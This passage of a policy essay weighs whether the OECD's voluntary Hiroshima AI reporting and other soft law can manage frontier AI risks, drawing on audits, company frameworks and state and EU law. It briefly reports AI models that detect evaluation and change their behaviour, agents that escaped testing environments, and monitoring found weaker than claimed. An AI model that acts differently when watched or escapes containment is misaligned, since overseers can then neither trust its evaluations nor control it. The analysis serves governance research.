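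This wider assessment matters because the system around an agent largely determines how much harm it can do. If a customer service agent can only draft replies for a human to send, a mistake is easy to catch. If the same model can also open customer records and issue refunds, a mistake or an attack may cost money before anyone notices, and tests of the model alone would not reveal the difference. A small company can also do this assessment, as one of the eight is a micro-enterprise that checks what each tool "could do without human action".

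The figures cover only organisations that chose to report. Many of these have some procedure for agent risks, but far fewer describe an assessment of the whole system. This count can help a regulator decide where guidance is most needed, and the OECD would have struggled to produce it from the open-ended answers of 2025.

Four things limit any stronger reading.

- **Self-selection.** An organisation with no procedures has little reason to volunteer. The share of all AI companies that look for agent risks is therefore probably below 77%.
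- **Self-description.** Some of the 20 may have described their practices generously. Equally, some of the 18 organisations that did not describe a whole-system assessment may carry one out.
- **Equal weighting.** A firm with a handful of internal research agents counts as much as one that puts agents into thousands of product releases. Only about five of the 31 organisations are leading model developers. All five could be among the eight, or none of them.
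- **Quality.** The count doesn't reveal whether an assessment found anything, or whether the company changed or delayed a product because of it.

No one can yet use the two reporting rounds to measure progress, because the questions changed in 2026 and about half of the 31 organisations had not reported before.

### What critics and participants say

Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 of the 2025 reports, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses. The survey used a convenience sample, so it can't represent the whole field. Brookings discloses donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one contributor has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The assessment is still fairly critical of what large companies submitted.

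The most serious criticism is that organisations' answers are hard to verify. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without much detail.

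The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's had 10, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. These companies clearly had different ideas of what the OECD wanted, though a longer report is not necessarily a better one. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide policy, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied extensively on links to other documents, which companies can later change. Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, relied heavily on safety frameworks and system cards they had already published, so their reports partly repeated what an interested reader could find elsewhere.

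Another problem is the mixture of participants. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the OECD defines eligible systems broadly enough to cover most AI. Participants have included a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP alongside OpenAI. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems, but its report was 43 pages long.

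Even an accurate report wouldn't prove that the Code had changed a company's behaviour. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so they may have adopted some of the practices they report because of that legislation.

Participants mainly reply that writing a report is useful in itself. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Many said that answering the questions had made legal, technical and other departments work together and agree on who was responsible for what. This account is plausible, and such coordination could improve safety in a company whose procedures are scattered. It probably matters less at a frontier laboratory with a large safety staff. Some interviewees also said they had mostly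 reorganised information that was already public.

The OECD adds that companies can learn from each other's reports and compare their practices. Business at OECD, which represents employers, welcomed the common format for similar reasons in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's site, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues for a common language because countries define risk and transparency differently. That language is still incomplete, as Ema and colleagues found that organisations used words such as "safety" and "transparency" in different senses, and participants have asked the OECD for a shared glossary.

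Participants are much less keen for others to compare them. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some attendees objected strongly. They feared that scores would discourage companies from taking part, and the OECD's summary adds that a ranking could penalise honesty. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness might score below one that hides it. But without some outside assessment, a careful developer gains little advantage over a careless one that writes a good report.

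Version 2.0 answers part of the criticism with tick-boxes, which make the reports easier to compare, and separate roles, which should reduce the number of irrelevant questions. Little has changed on verification. The OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, so anyone who wants to know whether a frontier developer's answers are true has to trust the developer or find someone with inside access. Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the work and what they found. Ema and colleagues would rather leave audits to other schemes, so that the reporting stays voluntary and open.

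## Is flexible, non-binding governance enough for frontier AI risks?

Flexible, non-binding governance is probably not enough by itself. Governments can agree on voluntary rules fairly quickly, and leading AI companies have set up safety procedures that no law required. But nobody can use a voluntary rule to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and a single release might be enough to cause the gravest harms. The OECD sees soft law as a complement to regulation, so a lot depends on whether governments regulate in time.

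### The OECD's case

In its 2023 chapter on emerging technology, the OECD argues that formal regulation is often a poor fit for early-stage technology. Regulators can't write rules as fast as the technology changes. New ethical and social problems may fall outside any regulator's remit or expertise, and when many industries use the same technology, several agencies have to co-ordinate. Companies may move abroad to avoid strict rules. Early rules may also not work as intended, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

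All of this applies to general-purpose AI. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and help with chemistry, which different agencies usually oversee. The OECD also points out that governments rarely conclude new treaties, so without a voluntary international code there may be no common rules for years.

Soft law can become partly enforceable. The International Society for Stem Cell Research cannot enforce its guidelines directly, but research institutions, funders and journals can make scientists comply with them. The society updated the guidelines in 2021, five years after the previous version, to cover advances such as human embryo culture and genome editing.

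The OECD also concedes some weaknesses. No legislature approves soft law, so it lacks the legitimacy of legislation, and the bodies that write it can skip the public consultation that lawmaking usually involves. Overlapping codes may interfere with one another. The main question for frontier AI is whether soft law works, and the OECD says only that soft law's efficacy "must be better addressed".

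It answers critics that soft law can come before binding law or work alongside it. It recommends backing voluntary rules with independent audits, liability, insurers that require compliance, and "government off-ramps", under which a regulator steps in if the voluntary arrangement fails. An off-ramp works only if the government has decided beforehand what counts as failure and already has the legal power to act.

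### Screening synthetic DNA

Synthetic biology, one of BNCT's subjects, is a good example of what a voluntary rule can achieve. A company that makes DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone with genes from a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 gene synthesis companies and organisations formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check every order for double-stranded genes against a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. In 2022 the members held about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, according to the OECD.

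That is impressive for a rule no government imposed, but how much it protects depends on the customer. If a careless researcher orders a dangerous sequence from a supplier chosen at random, the chance that the supplier screens is about 80%. Someone who wants to cause harm will look for a supplier that doesn't. Suppose there are ten suppliers of equal size and eight screen. A buyer who doesn't know which ones screen, and tries another after each refusal, has a 53% chance of finding one that doesn't within three attempts, while a buyer who already knows needs only one attempt.

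Screening still helps, because refusals delay an attacker and may attract attention. But the uncovered share matters much more for a catastrophic risk than for an ordinary one. A voluntary standard that covers 80% of the kitchen appliance market may prevent about 80% of the accidents, but screening that covers 80% of a market may not prevent an epidemic if one order from the remaining 20% can start it. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI when some developers stay outside voluntary schemes, as Meta and xAI have with the Hiroshima reporting. However, a company that doesn't report may still have good safeguards.

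To close the gap, governments would have to require every supplier to screen. The OECD suggests a weaker measure for soft law in general, making research funding conditional on compliance. That would affect university laboratories but not a buyer who doesn't need a grant.

### Who can make a developer stop?

The plainest objection to voluntary rules for frontier AI is that they give nobody the power to delay or withdraw a system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six governance arrangements on six requirements taken from political theory. One of the six was the set of voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories: their 2023 promises to the White House, their pledges at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and their own safety policies. Here is how they compare with three of the others:

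| Requirement | Voluntary commitments | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | US medical device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: public reasons for decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: someone can demand answers and impose consequences | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: someone can correct or halt the system | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
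| Non-domination: affected people can contest decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: decisions at the right level | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: no single point of failure | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

The voluntary commitments fail on four requirements, and the EU AI Act fails on none. Rost rates corrigibility under the voluntary commitments as strained rather than failing because laboratories can correct their own systems. However, no outside institution can make them do so under these commitments. The UK institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it can't block a release it considers unsafe.

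Rost designed the framework and was the only rater, so other people might well score some of these differently. Rost also acknowledges a deeper problem with the comparison, which is that the most capable systems in the sample are under the weakest rules. The commitments may do badly because they are voluntary, or because anyone would struggle to oversee such capable systems. If the second explanation is right, binding law would face the same difficulty. As a reason to take that explanation seriously, Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

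Companies do sometimes hold back by choice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But each company decided for itself when to slow down and remains free to decide when to speed up again.

### Promises under competition

Critics expect voluntary promises to weaken because a company that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept eight promises, on topics such as red teaming, security and public reporting. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed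 that it had done what the indicator describes.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only that July. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the first six places. Companies scored worst on their promise to secure model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

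These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some signatories also do little model development of their own. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its promises, and a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. The White House failed more clearly because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it obtained public promises but set up no way to monitor them.

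Many leading developers now publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are more specific than a general promise of safety. However, a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the frameworks varied substantially and had no common threshold for a dangerous capability (cited by Rost). Companies can also rewrite these frameworks.

In October 2026, the critic Nathan Calvin publicly criticized Anthropic's framework, accusing the company of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model. He described the wider strategy as a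 "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for its competitors.

This has some merit, since companies do copy each other's practices. But the strategy works best, as Amodei says, if the company stays at the frontier, and that limits how much it can slow down while its competitors continue. The OECD counts flexibility as an advantage of soft law, but here a company used it to drop a promise that bore directly on severe risk.

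### How much risk is acceptable?

The OECD's Framework starts from values that liberal democracies share. Two governments can share all of these values and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research, so somebody has to turn the values into a limit on acceptable risk.

At present the companies mostly do this themselves. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A government cannot determine from a list of democratic values whether a "low" risk is acceptable. Anthropic also reported changing its thresholds for automated AI research and for new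 biological and chemical weapons.

The OECD would answer that values are only a starting point, and that governments, experts and the public should work out the limits together. That is reasonable, but the OECD has not yet worked out limits this way for frontier AI.

China's rules suggest that governments may not need shared political values to agree on which AI disasters to avoid. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", which no OECD government would require. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows that official Chinese guidance warns of weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and that European and Californian rules cover the same dangers. Agreeing on how much risk to accept is harder, even for governments that agree on most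 things.

### Self-reports and outside review

The OECD doesn't verify what companies write in their Hiroshima reports. An outside review by METR in October 2026 gives some idea of what readers may be missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

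Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have learned this from Anthropic's own report, and would be even less likely to learn it from a questionnaire.

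Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages but did neither, and METR says none of METR's conclusions changed during the company's checks.

METR had much more access for two publications that followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR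 had secured the right to disclose this. The public therefore gets a better-informed assessment but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

Self-reports still have some value. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse. An outsider might never have found the gap.

According to Cotra, audits face a more basic problem because there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. A government could therefore require audits now without knowing what the auditors should measure.

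### What binding rules add

The EU's arrangement comes closest to the OECD's idea of soft law as a complement to binding law. The AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet those duties. Developers that don't sign must still meet the duties and show this in some other way.

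According to Zhang and colleagues, a signatory must set up a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework must have several tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. The developer must also estimate when its models might exceed the highest tier. It has two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

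In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also gives them 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

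These laws overlap a good deal with the Hiroshima reporting, which also covers risk evaluation, governance and incidents. A large developer can probably reuse much of the same material, so its Hiroshima report may add little beyond a common format. The reporting should add more for smaller firms and for countries without such laws. The main difference is that a developer breaks the law in California if it ignores its published framework, but risks removal from an OECD web page if it ignores its Hiroshima report.

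Even so, the binding rules have large gaps. Rost points out that SB 53 gives California no authority over whether a developer releases a model, and the developer still writes its own framework. Congress could also override the state laws. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked draft bill by Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of them with federal rules. The EU can order non-compliant systems off the market, but it needs working regulators to do so. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both national authorities that the Act requires. Delays to technical standards have pushed some deadlines back to late 2027. The OECD is right that regulation lags, although governments cause some of the delay.

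China already requires providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mostly addresses harmful content and security problems, so it doesn't yet do much about catastrophic risk.

A stronger option is an international agreement to limit AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap the computing power used to train a model. The cap would last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because developers would keep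 improving their data and algorithms.

Finke assumes that no signatory could force another to comply, so countries would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. They follow OECD Recommendations mostly for the same reason. A breach would be easier to recognise under a treaty with a numerical cap, provided that other countries could find out about it.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

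Agile regulation depends on learning from mistakes. This is sensible when people can recover from them, but if the first serious failure is an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, it will be too late to revise the rules.

Learning from near misses is part of managing frontier AI risks. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), posted on the OECD's blog on 4 December 2026, mentions recent incidents in which AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments. Governments can respond to such warnings if they hear about them early enough.

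Policy makers may still have to act on weak evidence. Régis and colleagues discuss the "evidence dilemma" of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by an international group of experts. Policy makers can act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. Tests may show, for example, that a model can help with certain cyberattacks, but not how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy.

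Régis and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the OECD, suggest relying less on prediction and more on resilience. They present a guide that three researchers developed with support from Mila, a Montreal AI institute. Under this approach, governments would reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt. A hospital with good offline backups will cope better with a cyberattack whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%, so the government can pay for backups without knowing the figure. It doesn't need an AI developer's consent either, which makes resilience a natural subject for OECD advice.

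Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends similar preparation between states. If governments draft commitments in advance, they can act quickly in an emergency, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons. Whether they would use the drafts still depends on political will at the time.

Resilience works best against harms that leave most of society able to respond. It helps much less against an AI system that people can no longer control, because it might interfere with the response. Protection against that risk has to come mostly from the few companies able to build such a system, before they put it to use. Better-prepared hospitals and power grids give those companies no reason to delay using it.
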